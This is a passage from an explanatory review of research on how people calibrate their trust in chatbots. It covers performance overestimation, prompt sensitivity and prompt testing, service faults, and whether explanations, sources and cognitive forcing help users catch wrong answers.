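A user may also need to judge how well she has done with a chatbot's help, for instance before handing in a report. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. On average, they got about 13 right, three more than a large group working without AI in an earlier study, but thought they had got 16.5 right.

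Participants were almost as confident in their wrong answers (77% on average) as in their right ones (82%). Most had relied heavily on ChatGPT, often pasting in the questions and accepting its answers. Those who said they had used it only to check their own work also overestimated their scores. They scored 10.5 on average but guessed 16.

People also overestimate themselves on these problems without AI, but only about half as much, according to Fernandes and colleagues' statistical model. Without AI, weak performers overestimated themselves more than strong ones, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. With AI, people overestimated themselves about equally, whatever their skill. A second study with 452 people replicated these findings. The researchers had promised participants extra pay for judging their performance accurately, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate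 our cognitive performance*.

People who claimed more technical understanding of AI were no better at judging their own test results. They overestimated them slightly more, with a correlation of 0.21, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Because they rated their own understanding, the correlation may just reflect that people who think highly of their knowledge also think highly of their test results, so it isn't good evidence that learning about AI makes people worse judges of themselves. Two other aspects of AI literacy, critical appraisal and practical application, had no reliable relation to the error.

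Professionals can make the same kind of mistake in work they know well. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they already knew. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had saved them 20% of their time. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

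The programmers knew how long each task had taken, but not how long it would have taken without AI. In a February 2026 update, METR said that programmers were probably working faster with AI by then. It could not reliably estimate how much faster, because many programmers now kept tasks they did not want to do without AI out of the experiment. The 19% figure is therefore out of date, but the original trial still shows that experienced people can be wrong even about whether a tool is saving them time.

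In 2026, Valerio Capraro and colleagues asked people difficult questions and let them decline to answer. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that with AI advice, average confidence rose from 30% to 76% and the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 44% to 3%. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. The researchers had deliberately made the advice wrong, as NeuronFeed's *AI advice eliminates human willingness to say I don't know, study finds* explains, so the experiment shows how readily people accept bad advice but not how often chatbots give it.

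*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a study of 704 people, found that participants underestimated, on average, how many of six questions they would get right on a final test. People who had not used AI underestimated their score by 0.93 questions, and people who had used it without any special feedback or rewards by 0.53. The differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. Participants' confidence also distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones fairly well, with scores of 0.75 and 0.70. Using AI therefore does not always make people overconfident, and whether it does clearly depends on the task.

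It is hard to say how the older experiments would turn out with today's models. If a newer chatbot got 17 of the 20 logic problems right, people who guessed 16.5 would be almost perfectly calibrated without having learned anything. They still might not know which three answers were wrong.

### Does experience correct the errors?

Experience may help users predict what an AI system will do. People revise their expectations more after a wrong answer than after a right one, so they learn from the mistakes they notice, and heavy users are not much bothered by nonsensical answers. Many users also know that chatbots invent things. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 82% of participants were familiar with hallucinations, and 68% said they had encountered them.

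But the same study suggests why this experience may not be enough. Of those who had come across hallucinations, 58% said they recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content. That works when the content is visibly poor, but not when a well-written answer gives the wrong notice period. Some participants (14%) were unsure whether they had ever been affected, and one said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

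*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes fluent, instant answers as another obstacle. People are more likely to stop and check their work when a task feels difficult, and these answers remove much of that feeling, especially for novices. As a result, a user may not look for the error that would have taught her something. Earlier good experiences can make this worse by giving people a reason to accept the next answer without checking it.

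Suppose a chatbot gives a user 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong but only 4 look wrong. She notices the 4 and concludes that the chatbot is right 96% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. The company then releases a new version that fixes only those 4 errors. The chatbot is now right 94% of the time, but she sees no errors to learn from and may stop checking. She still overestimates its accuracy by 6 percentage points.

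Like the tenant who pays an extra month's rent, she may never find out about the remaining errors. Measuring how far this limits experienced users in practice would require following the same people for months and repeatedly testing their predictions. Most of the experiments described here lasted a single session.

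## How much control does a prompt give?

A user who cannot predict a chatbot's answer can still try to change it by rewriting her prompt. This often works, and sometimes one added sentence turns a useless answer into a good one. But a prompt only changes how likely each answer is, so she can easily be wrong about which changes helped.

### How a prompt acts

A prompt changes the probabilities from which a chatbot draws each word fragment. Suppose a user asks for an email to a colleague, and the model gives "Hi" an 80% chance of being the first word and "Dear" a 20% chance. She adds "in a formal tone", and each word now has a 50% chance. This quadruples the odds of "Dear", from 1:4 to 1:1, but about half of her emails will still begin with "Hi". The first word then affects the probabilities of all the words after it, so the same prompt can produce two very different emails.

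Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, built software that lets users set the strength of such a phrase with a slider. It runs the model with the phrase and without it, and compares the probabilities of each possible fragment. The slider sets the number λ in this formula:

log p(λ) = log p(without) + λ × [log p(with) − log p(without)]

At λ = 0 the phrase has no effect, and at λ = 1 it has its ordinary effect. At λ = 2, the odds of "Dear" quadruple twice, to 4:1, which is an 80% chance. At λ = 3 its chance is 94%. An ordinary chatbot has no slider, so a user who wants more formality can only write "very formal" and see what happens.

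Prohibitions in a prompt work in the same way. The instruction "Do not mention prices" makes prices less likely to appear, but it does not block them as a filter on the finished text would. Training can make models follow prohibitions more reliably, but there is still some chance that they won't.

Some services let developers switch off the random draw, so the model always continues with the most probable fragment. Repeating a prompt then gives much the same answer, but the developer still cannot predict how rewording the prompt will change it.

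### A better prompt or a lucky run

Suppose a user wants a chatbot to turn meeting notes into a list of tasks. Her old prompt gave a usable list in 6 of 10 runs, and a new wording gives one in 8 of 10. The standard error of this improvement measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance if she repeated the comparison. Here it is √(0.6 × 0.4/10 + 0.8 × 0.2/10) = 0.2, or 20 percentage points, which is as large as the improvement. If both wordings worked 70% of the time, the new one would still produce at least two more usable lists than the old one in about 23% of such comparisons. With 40 runs of each wording and the same success rates, the standard error would fall to 10 points. The improvement would then be two standard errors, which is roughly where researchers begin to take a difference seriously.

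Hardly anyone runs a prompt ten times, let alone forty. More often, a user who gets a bad answer changes something and tries again. If her prompt works 60% of the time, resending it unchanged after a failure would also work 60% of the time. So if she adds "please" after every failure, the word will seem to fix the problem in six cases out of ten, even if it does nothing. She could collect many useless tricks this way, each of which had appeared to work.

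*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) distinguishes exploratory prompting, which means trying new prompts to discover what a model does, from prompting studies, which vary prompts systematically to confirm a hypothesis. Ordinary users do a lot of exploratory prompting but rarely confirm what they find.

People who write prompts at work have the same habit, as Desmond and Brachman (2024) found in *Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise*. They analysed 1,523 prompt edits from 57 sessions on a company's internal platform in 2023. The most common kind of edit changed the wording but roughly kept the meaning. In 22% of cases people made several changes at once, and about one edit in five came with a change to the model or its settings, which made it hard to tell what had caused any improvement. 11% of the edits undid or repeated an earlier one, perhaps because people had forgotten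 what they had already tried. Desmond and Brachman chose long sessions with many edits, so these figures describe people who tinker a lot.

### What the early studies found

Soon after chatbots became popular, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues studied how people without AI expertise design prompts (*Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, 2023). According to Desmond and Brachman's summary, the participants generalised too much from single cases and expected language models to act like humans.

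Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024), in *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, gave 16 people tasks in PowerPoint and Excel, such as making an animated project timeline. Each person used two assistants built on GPT-4. One was a plain chatbot, and the other also drew on the software's documentation and suggested improvements to the user's prompts. The second assistant's PowerPoint instructions were 64% accurate on average, compared with 38% for the plain chatbot.

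Nobody finished any task with either assistant. On average, people completed between 35% and 55% of the steps, and the differences between the assistants were small enough to be due to chance. Ten of the 16 participants began with a general "how to" question of the kind they would type into a search engine. Only five used the suggested improvements, and several of the others thought they already knew how to write prompts. Two people who split a task into steps and asked about each one separately got the instructions they wanted.

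Eleven people lacked the words for what they wanted. One tried "flip" and "move" to describe an animation and, when the answer did not help, could not tell whether the prompt, the computer or the answer was at fault. This uncertainty makes it hard to learn from failure, because each possible fault has a different remedy. Another person searched PowerPoint for a "zigzag" option that the plain chatbot had invented. A newer chatbot would probably invent fewer menu options, and users can now often send it a screenshot instead of a description, but they would still have to recognise a wrong instruction.

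Other early research showed that models could react strongly to details that mean nothing to a human reader. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the formatting of prompts that contained a few solved examples. This changed LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, though typical differences were smaller. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions were also sensitive to formatting. How well a format worked on one model was a poor guide to how well it would work on another, so a user who had learned what suited one model might have to start again with the next.

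Rewording a prompt still matters. According to *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of research on prompting, slight rephrasing commonly changes the output, and the same prompt commonly produces different answers. A different answer is not necessarily better or worse, so it is more useful to ask which changes improve answers consistently.

### Which prompting advice still holds

In 2025, a group at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania began to test popular prompting advice by running the same questions many times. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that the effects of prompts varied a lot and depended on how success was measured. Suppose one prompt gets every question right in 7 of 10 runs, while another gets half of the questions right every time and the rest in 3 of 10 runs. The first prompt has the higher average accuracy, at 70%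 against 65%. Someone who needs a correct answer every time would prefer the second, because it meets that standard on half of the questions and the first meets it on none.

For years, one of the best-known pieces of prompting advice was to tell a model to "think step by step", which encourages it to write out a chain of thought before answering. In *Prompting Science Report 2* (2025), Meincke and colleagues tested this instruction on eight models with 198 difficult science questions, asking each question 25 times per condition. The instruction could make answers less consistent, and it could reduce the performance of reasoning models, which already produce a chain of thought by default. Advice that helped with older models had therefore become useless or slightly harmful with some newer ones, and a user who tried it only occasionally would probably not have noticed.

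*Prompting Science Report 3* (Meincke et al., 2025) found that offering a model a tip or threatening it had no significant effect on accuracy, although Google co-founder Sergey Brin had claimed that threats work. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all recommended giving the model an expert persona, such as "math teacher" or "tax expert". Penn Today reports that when the same group tested six models on graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law, these personas did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes made the results worse.

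These tests used exam questions with known answers, so they provide little evidence about style. A persona may well make an explanation easier for a child to follow, even if it does not improve accuracy. Wording can also strongly affect whether a model complies with a request. In an experiment listed in Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights*, persuasion techniques that work on people raised GPT-4o-mini's compliance rate from 33.3% to 72.0%.

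This difference makes sense because a threat gives the model no information that helps it solve a physics problem, while "explain this to a child" describes the answer the user wants. Advice to give the model missing information should therefore stay useful longer than advice to use phrases that add none, and an experiment on training supports this.

### Stating what you want

In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained 30 people with little prompting experience. Each had to write prompts that would reproduce existing programs, such as a travel-advice chatbot or a version of Connect Four with some unusual rules. Participants could try out the games or read sample conversations, but they had to work out for themselves what to ask for.

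Fifteen people, chosen at random, practised stating requirements, such as "the board has 8 rows and 6 columns". A tutoring program pointed out what they had left out or got wrong. If someone wrote only "use keys to move pieces" for Tetris, the program might show a faulty version in which pieces could also move upwards. The other 15 watched a 20-minute video on prompting techniques and then practised with ChatGPT. Both groups trained for 40 minutes.

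The score was the average of the percentage of necessary requirements that a person's prompt stated correctly and the percentage of desired features that appeared when GPT-4o followed the prompt.

| Result | Requirements training | Ordinary prompting training |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15 | 15 |
| Average score before training | 21.9% | 24.8% |
| Average gain | 19.1 points | 0.7 points |
| Gain when a newer model, o3-mini, followed the same prompts | 23 points | 2 points |
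| People who changed requirements when revising a prompt | 8 | 2 |

Software that rewrites prompts automatically could not make up the difference. It raised the gain for people with ordinary training to 7.3 points by adding some features that most users would want, such as a message when a game ends in a tie. But the software added nothing to cross out the winning squares in any of the 51 prompts where people forgot to ask for it. Nothing in those prompts indicated that they wanted this feature.

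The comparison somewhat favours the requirements training, because half of the score measured what that group had practised. Its members also spent longer on their prompts in the final test, 19 minutes against 14. However, the programs their prompts produced also improved, by 12.7 points, so they had learned more than how to write longer lists. They were still far from proficient, with an average final score of 41%.

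These people may have just become clearer about the task, rather than better at using a language model, and much of the evidence supports this. During training they never wrote a full prompt or saw how a model responded to one. The tutoring program compared their requirements with a list written by experts. Their prompts also worked at least as well with a model that had played no part in the training, and a human programmer would have needed most of the same information. Participants in one game were told to write for ChatGPT "or a student in an intro to CS class".

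Nobody can state every requirement in a prompt, so a user still has to know what the model will do without being told. This can vary even within one task. When GPT-4o wrote a text-only version of Connect Four, it always included a message showing whose turn it was, whether or not the prompt mentioned it. When it wrote a version with graphics, it included the message for only one of the six people who had correctly asked for it. A user who learned from the text-only version that she didn't need to ask for the message would be wrong to assume the same of the graphical one.

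*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* compares prompting to spreadsheet modelling in the early days of the personal computer, as a skill that determines how much people gain from a tool. Both skills require a clear idea of the task. The comparison is weaker for knowledge of the tool, because a spreadsheet formula gives the same result every time, so a user only has to learn what it does once.

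Clear prompts also have limits. The participants in this experiment had a finished program to copy, whereas people often discover what they want only when they see a draft. Users also sometimes do not know which facts matter. The tenant asking about her notice period can state clearly that she wants the legal minimum, but she may not realise that she has to say which country she lives in. Thu and Kocaballi (2025), in *From Prompting to Partnering*, interviewed eight ChatGPT users and found that they were much better at correcting answers in their own fields than in others. One who had asked about aerospace engineering thought the answer looked very comprehensive but could not judge its accuracy.

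### Feeling in control

On-screen controls may be easier to use than words for setting a text's style. Zhang and colleagues asked 12 daily chatbot users to reproduce a series of target texts, once with sliders, switches and menus and once by chatting with the same small model. Each target had four properties, such as tone, format or audience. People's texts had an average of 3.61 of the four with the controls, compared with 3.31 with chat alone.

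That is a modest improvement in a very small study. People's sense of control improved more. On average, they rated the controls 5.92 for adjusting and steering the output, and chat 4.00. They had some reason to feel more in control. When a user clicked on a slider, the software highlighted the words that the slider had made more or less likely. In a separate test, these highlights correctly predicted 81% of the time how moving the slider would change a word's probability. But the experiment only measured whether the text had the right style and contents, not whether it was true. With a slider for confidence, the tenant could make a wrong notice period sound more certain.

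People can also feel in control when they have given much of it away. For *Resume-ing Control* (2026), Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 people in the United States who used AI in recruiting. Most felt that they alone made the hiring decisions, and one called herself "the deciding factor". Yet many used AI to write the job description, the interview questions and the criteria for judging candidates, and then to summarise what each candidate had said.

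One recruiter let an AI agent screen applications and advanced the 15% it approved to an interview "almost blindly". She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and because, she said, "the bot is only gonna do what I tell the bot to do". But being responsible for a mistake does not enable her to prevent it, and her second reason overestimates how much a prompt controls. An instruction to select experienced candidates, for example, leaves open what counts as experience, and the agent will apply some standard whether or not the recruiter has thought of one.

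Another recruiter put AI summaries of interviews in candidates' files for the hiring manager. Full transcripts existed, but people very rarely read them. A manager who chooses between two candidates from these summaries makes the final decision, but if a summary leaves out one candidate's best answer, she will not know to consider it. She could reject every recommendation the AI makes and still depend on what it includes in the summaries.

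The interviews cannot show how often this changed who got a job, because Surati and colleagues relied on what recruiters told them and did not compare decisions made with and without AI. Recruiters also depended on other people's summaries and criteria before they had AI, but they could ask a colleague why she had left something out, and they would probably have learned over time whose notes to trust.

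### When the service changes

A prompt that works well with a particular model, system prompt and settings may work less well when the company changes any of them. Answers can also get worse when the model stays the same but the company makes a mistake in running it. In September 2025, Anthropic published a report on three technical faults that had made some of Claude's answers worse during August and early September. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It first affected 0.8% of that model's requests, but after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic, the share rose to 16% in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally gave a high probability to fragments of text that should almost never have appeared, so a few people who had written in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.

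Users had complained for weeks, but Anthropic's own tests had not clearly detected the problem. The reports were also confusing, because the faults affected different people in different ways. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too. One user could therefore repeatedly get poor answers while a colleague with the same prompt noticed nothing. The affected user might reasonably have blamed the wording and started to rewrite a perfectly good prompt.

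Developers who pay for direct access to a model can often choose a dated version, whose weights stay the same until the company retires it. A dated version would not have protected them from these faults, because the weights had not changed. Most people who use a chatbot through its website cannot choose a dated version.

A careful user can periodically rerun a few prompts whose correct answers she knows. This would reveal a drastic change quickly, but smaller ones are harder to tell from bad luck. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server, someone who sent 100 separate requests would expect fewer than one to be affected. Even if her prompt's success rate fell from 80% to 60%, she would need about 40 runs from before the change and 40 from after it for the difference to reach two standard errors. She would also need to have done the first 40 before she had any reason to suspect a problem.

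## Do explanations help users tell right answers from wrong ones?

An explanation usually makes people more willing to accept an AI system's answer, whether or not the answer is right. It helps them tell right answers from wrong ones mainly when it makes the answer easier to check.

Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers measure it by the share of correct advice that people accept and the share of wrong advice that they reject. They need both measures because an explanation can improve one and worsen the other.

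Suppose a user answers 100 yes-or-no questions with the help of an AI system that gives the right answer to 80 of them. She accepts 90% of its right answers, which gives her 72 correct decisions. She also accepts 60% of its 20 wrong answers and rejects the other 8. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question leaves her with the right one, so she makes 80 correct decisions in all. When the system adds explanations, she accepts 95% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones, and makes 76 + 5 = 81 correct decisions. She accepts 91 answers instead of 84, but gets only one more question right.

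The same change in her behaviour would lead to fewer correct decisions if the system were worse. If the system were right on only 50 of the 100 questions, she would make 65 correct decisions without explanations (45 + 20) and 60 with them (47.5 + 12.5). So when explanations improve accuracy in an experiment, they may only have made people accept more advice from a system that was usually right.

Judging reliance by outcomes can be unfair to an individual. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two identical loan applications on which an AI system gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so accepting the advice was "appropriate" in one case and "inappropriate" in the other, although nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld would rather ask whether the user relied on whichever was more likely to be right, herself or the AI, given what she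 knew. But when groups of people receive the same advice, comparing how often they accept it when it is right and when it is wrong still shows whether explanations helped them spot errors.

### What explanations do to the two rates

Before chatbots, an explanation was typically a list of the factors that had most influenced a prediction, or a text with the most influential words highlighted. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that such explanations often did not improve decisions more than the prediction alone did. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites another analysis, of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone.

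Language models can explain an answer in ordinary sentences. Marusich and colleagues tested whether such explanations help by asking 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. For each of 20 cases, participants saw a table of facts and a prediction by GPT-4o. Some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People given neutral explanations followed the AI more often than people given no explanation, but the explanations did not measurably change accuracy.

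The reason seems to be that people became less discerning. Those who saw only the prediction followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. Explanations narrowed this gap, raising people's acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as their acceptance of right ones. This evidence is weaker than the main result, because the researchers looked for the pattern afterwards and graphed it without testing it. The extremely persuasive explanations did not make people follow the AI more than the neutral ones did, but they slowed people's decisions.

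Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Participants saw photographs, technical details and a verdict by GPT-5.1, which agreed with three car experts on 75% of the cars. Explanations raised the share of correct verdicts that people accepted from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong verdicts they rejected went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Overall accuracy rose from about 62% to 65%, still below the 75% that someone would have scored by accepting every verdict.

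Half of the participants also saw what the model concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall verdict was right equally often whether or not these two assessments agreed. Agreement was therefore no sign that the verdict was right, but participants treated it as confirmation. When the assessments agreed, showing them raised acceptance of correct verdicts from 70.8% to 80.0% and reduced rejection of wrong ones from 37.5% to 25.0%. When they disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. Both assessments came from the same model, so they were much less independent than assessments from two human experts would be.

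Explanations did improve both rates in one experiment. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 university students ten logic questions like those in the American law school admission test. All the students saw ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right. One group saw only these answers, and each of the other groups also received one kind of help. Each question had four options, so a student could reject a wrong answer and still choose another wrong one. The researchers therefore counted how often students replaced a wrong answer with the right one.

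| What students saw | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The students who saw ChatGPT's explanations were the only group to beat the 60% that the model scored by itself. Even with the explanations, they left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected. Each group had only 20 people. Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for corrected errors as for overall accuracy, which may be a copying mistake, and they report no test for how often students accepted right answers.

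Explanations did not help students solve visual puzzles in which they chose the missing panel of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 students answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer, and then saw an explanation, either in words or as a heat map of the image. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. In another experiment with 100 students, neither kind of explanation reliably improved accuracy more than the answer alone.

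### Sources and contradictions

A source gives the user something to compare the answer with. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI system called Theta answered half of the questions correctly. It gave some answers alone and others with an explanation, three clickable sources, or both.

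| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Rejected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources without explanations made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. People did very badly overall because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study. Without explanations or sources, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones.

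Sources alone gave the best overall accuracy, but only because Theta was wrong so often. If people kept the same two rates with a system that was right 90% of the time, they would get about 74% of questions right with both an explanation and sources, and 69% with sources alone. The two would tie if the system were right about 57% of the time. People would probably behave differently with a better system, so these figures are only a rough guide to what a company should show its users.

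Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who were offered sources but didn't open any. People spent 2.11 minutes on a question if they clicked and 1.08 if they didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so the difference in accuracy may partly reflect that careful people click more.

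Adding sources also reassured people when Theta gave a wrong answer, raising their average confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Irrelevant or invented sources could give people the same reassurance but no way to find the error.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta's explanation for its wrong answer about Brazil put the country's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Anyone who divided one number by the other could see that the answer was wrong, without already knowing anything about South America. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions,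 and with only three of them, the difference may partly reflect the particular questions.

### Warnings and statements of uncertainty

Many chatbots display a general warning that they can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), finds the evidence for such warnings weak and mixed. In one study it covers, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its advice on diagnoses. This makes sense, because a warning that appears with every answer doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

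More specific information seems to help more. Blanchard and colleagues describe research by Cabrera and colleagues in which people learned where an AI system tended to fail. This helped them find its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. Knowing where a system tends to fail improves the user's functional understanding of it, but someone has to find the pattern first, and the pattern may no longer apply after the company changes the model.

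A system can also state its confidence in each answer. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, this helped people when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. The probabilities shown in the logic experiment did not help, and overall accuracy was slightly lower with them than without. Cohen and colleagues got these probabilities by asking ChatGPT-5 how confident it was in each option. It often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so users who trusted the numbers would have had little reason to doubt that answer.

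### How much checking costs

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong advice partly because checking it isn't worth the effort. People can solve the problem themselves, check the AI's answer or accept it, and they tend to choose the option with the best balance of effort and reward.

Suppose a user earns 100 pence for a right answer to a maze puzzle, and the AI is right 80% of the time. For simplicity, assume solving the maze and checking the AI's explanation both always lead to the right answer. Accepting the AI's answer unchecked takes no effort and earns her 80 pence on average. If the maze is easy and solving it takes effort worth 10 pence to her, solving it herself leaves her with a net gain of 90 pence. She then has little reason to accept the AI's answer unchecked, so an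 explanation makes little difference to how often she accepts a wrong one.

Solving a hard maze herself would take 60 pence worth of effort and gain her only 40 pence, so without an explanation she accepts the AI's answer. If the AI highlights a path that takes only 5 pence worth of effort to check, she gains 95 pence by checking it. But if the explanation is confusing and takes 25 pence worth of effort to check, she would gain only 75 pence and is better off accepting the answer unchecked. Doubling the reward would make even the confusing explanation worth checking, because she would gain 175 pence by checking it and 160 pence by accepting the answer unchecked.

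In five experiments with 731 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations led people to accept fewer wrong answers on harder mazes, but not on easy ones. Explanations helped more when they were easier to understand, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when a right one earned them more money. People also put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand or that came with harder mazes.

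But people can only judge whether checking is worthwhile based on what they believe. If the person with the hard maze believes the AI is right 97% of the time, accepting its answer seems worth 97 pence, so she won't bother with a check that would leave her with 95. Since users often overestimate chatbots, they may check too rarely even when checking is easy.

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. For a single decision, it matters much less whether an explanation reports how the system reached its answer. For example, a highlighted path lets anyone verify that a maze has a way out, because they can follow it with a finger. If the path runs through a wall, they know only that the explanation is wrong, because the maze may still have another way out.

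The same kind of explanation can be conclusive for one question and useless for another. If an AI system gives Ulm as Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence confirming it in a reliable encyclopedia, the user needs to check nothing else. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights a few enthusiastic phrases, she still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may have gone on to call the film terrible. A link to the relevant tenancy law would let the tenant confirm her notice period, but a well-written paragraph about why tenants must give notice would not.

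To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judge that the explanations let people verify the AI's answers in only five of them. In all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, people also did better when they saw the AI's answers and confidence scores without any explanation. The pattern is very clear, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves and proposed their theory to explain these same results, so later experiments are a fairer test.

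Most of the 2026 results fit this account. The explanations of car prices gave the model's reasons but did not tell people what similar cars had sold for. Mishra and colleagues suggest this is why people could not use them to find errors. Similarly, an explanation of why a student will probably pass is mostly an interpretation of facts already in the table, and nobody can verify the prediction until the student gets her grades.

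The logic questions are a harder case. Everything a student needs to verify an answer is on the page, so an explanation can point out a flaw in an argument and she can check whether it is there. But Fok and Weld classified the explanations in an earlier experiment on logic questions as not allowing verification. If they were right, the new explanations must have differed from those in some way.

One possible difference is that Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain how each of the four options related to the argument, not just the option it preferred. Fok and Weld had predicted that this would matter. In their example, a user has to decide which of a maze's three exits is closest. Showing her the shortest path to one exit hardly helps, because she still has to find the other two, but she can compare the exits if she sees the shortest path to each. Similarly, a student who reads about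 all four options may notice that another answer has a better case than the one ChatGPT chose.

Explanations did not help with the visual puzzles, even though these also contain everything needed to verify an answer. A student who reads that the shapes rotate from one panel to the next still has to find the shapes and rotate them in her head, which may take nearly as much effort as solving the puzzle. The cost-benefit account could explain this result, but there are other possible reasons. For example, the verbal explanations of the puzzles came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and may have been worse.

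Payment could also matter. Cohen and colleagues paid students for each correct answer, while the people who judged students' grades, car prices and Theta's facts received a fixed sum. Being paid per correct answer may have made the students more willing to read the explanations carefully. But payment cannot fully account for the difference, because the students who solved the visual puzzles were paid in the same way.

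One weakness of both accounts is that researchers can easily decide after an experiment that its explanations must have been hard to check. A stricter test would first measure how hard each kind of explanation is to check, for instance by timing how long people take to find a planted error with it. Researchers could then predict which explanations will help before giving them to a new group.

### Making people think before they see the advice

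Designers can also make users think harder instead of making answers easier to check. For example, they can ask users to answer first, or delay the AI's explanation. Researchers call such measures "cognitive forcing". According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that these measures made people less likely to accept advice, whether it was wrong or right. People performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least.

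Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose the user from the first example, who accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, has to write down her own answer before she sees the AI's. She now accepts only 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If the AI is right on 80 of 100 questions, she accepts 64 right answers and rejects 12 wrong ones, for 76 correct decisions, four fewer than before. If it is right on 50, she makes 40 + 30 = 70 correct decisions, five more than before. In both cases she spends more time and effort.

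Another drawback of answering first is that people may stick to their own answer when they feel sure of it. The 27 students who did the visual puzzles all answered before they saw the AI's choice. When the two answers differed, the least confident students switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, and the most confident switched 35.9% of the time. Whether this is sensible or harmful depends on how well their confidence predicts whether they are right.

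Fok and Weld describe a version in which the system gives evidence for and against several options but doesn't recommend one. The user then has no answer to simply accept, but the system also saves her much less time.

A service could ask for people's own judgment only when the AI's confidence is low. Cohen and colleagues calculated how this would have worked for 20 students who had seen the AI's probabilities for each visual puzzle. Their rule kept the AI's top answer if its probability was more than 10 percentage points above that of the second most likely answer, and otherwise used the student's answer. It would have got 69.5% of the puzzles right, compared with the students' 60.5%. None of the students actually worked under this rule, and it depends on the AI having low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. On the logic questions, the rule would have kept many of the wrong answers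 that ChatGPT-5 gave with high confidence.

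## How much of a model's working can be seen, and can it be shown to users?

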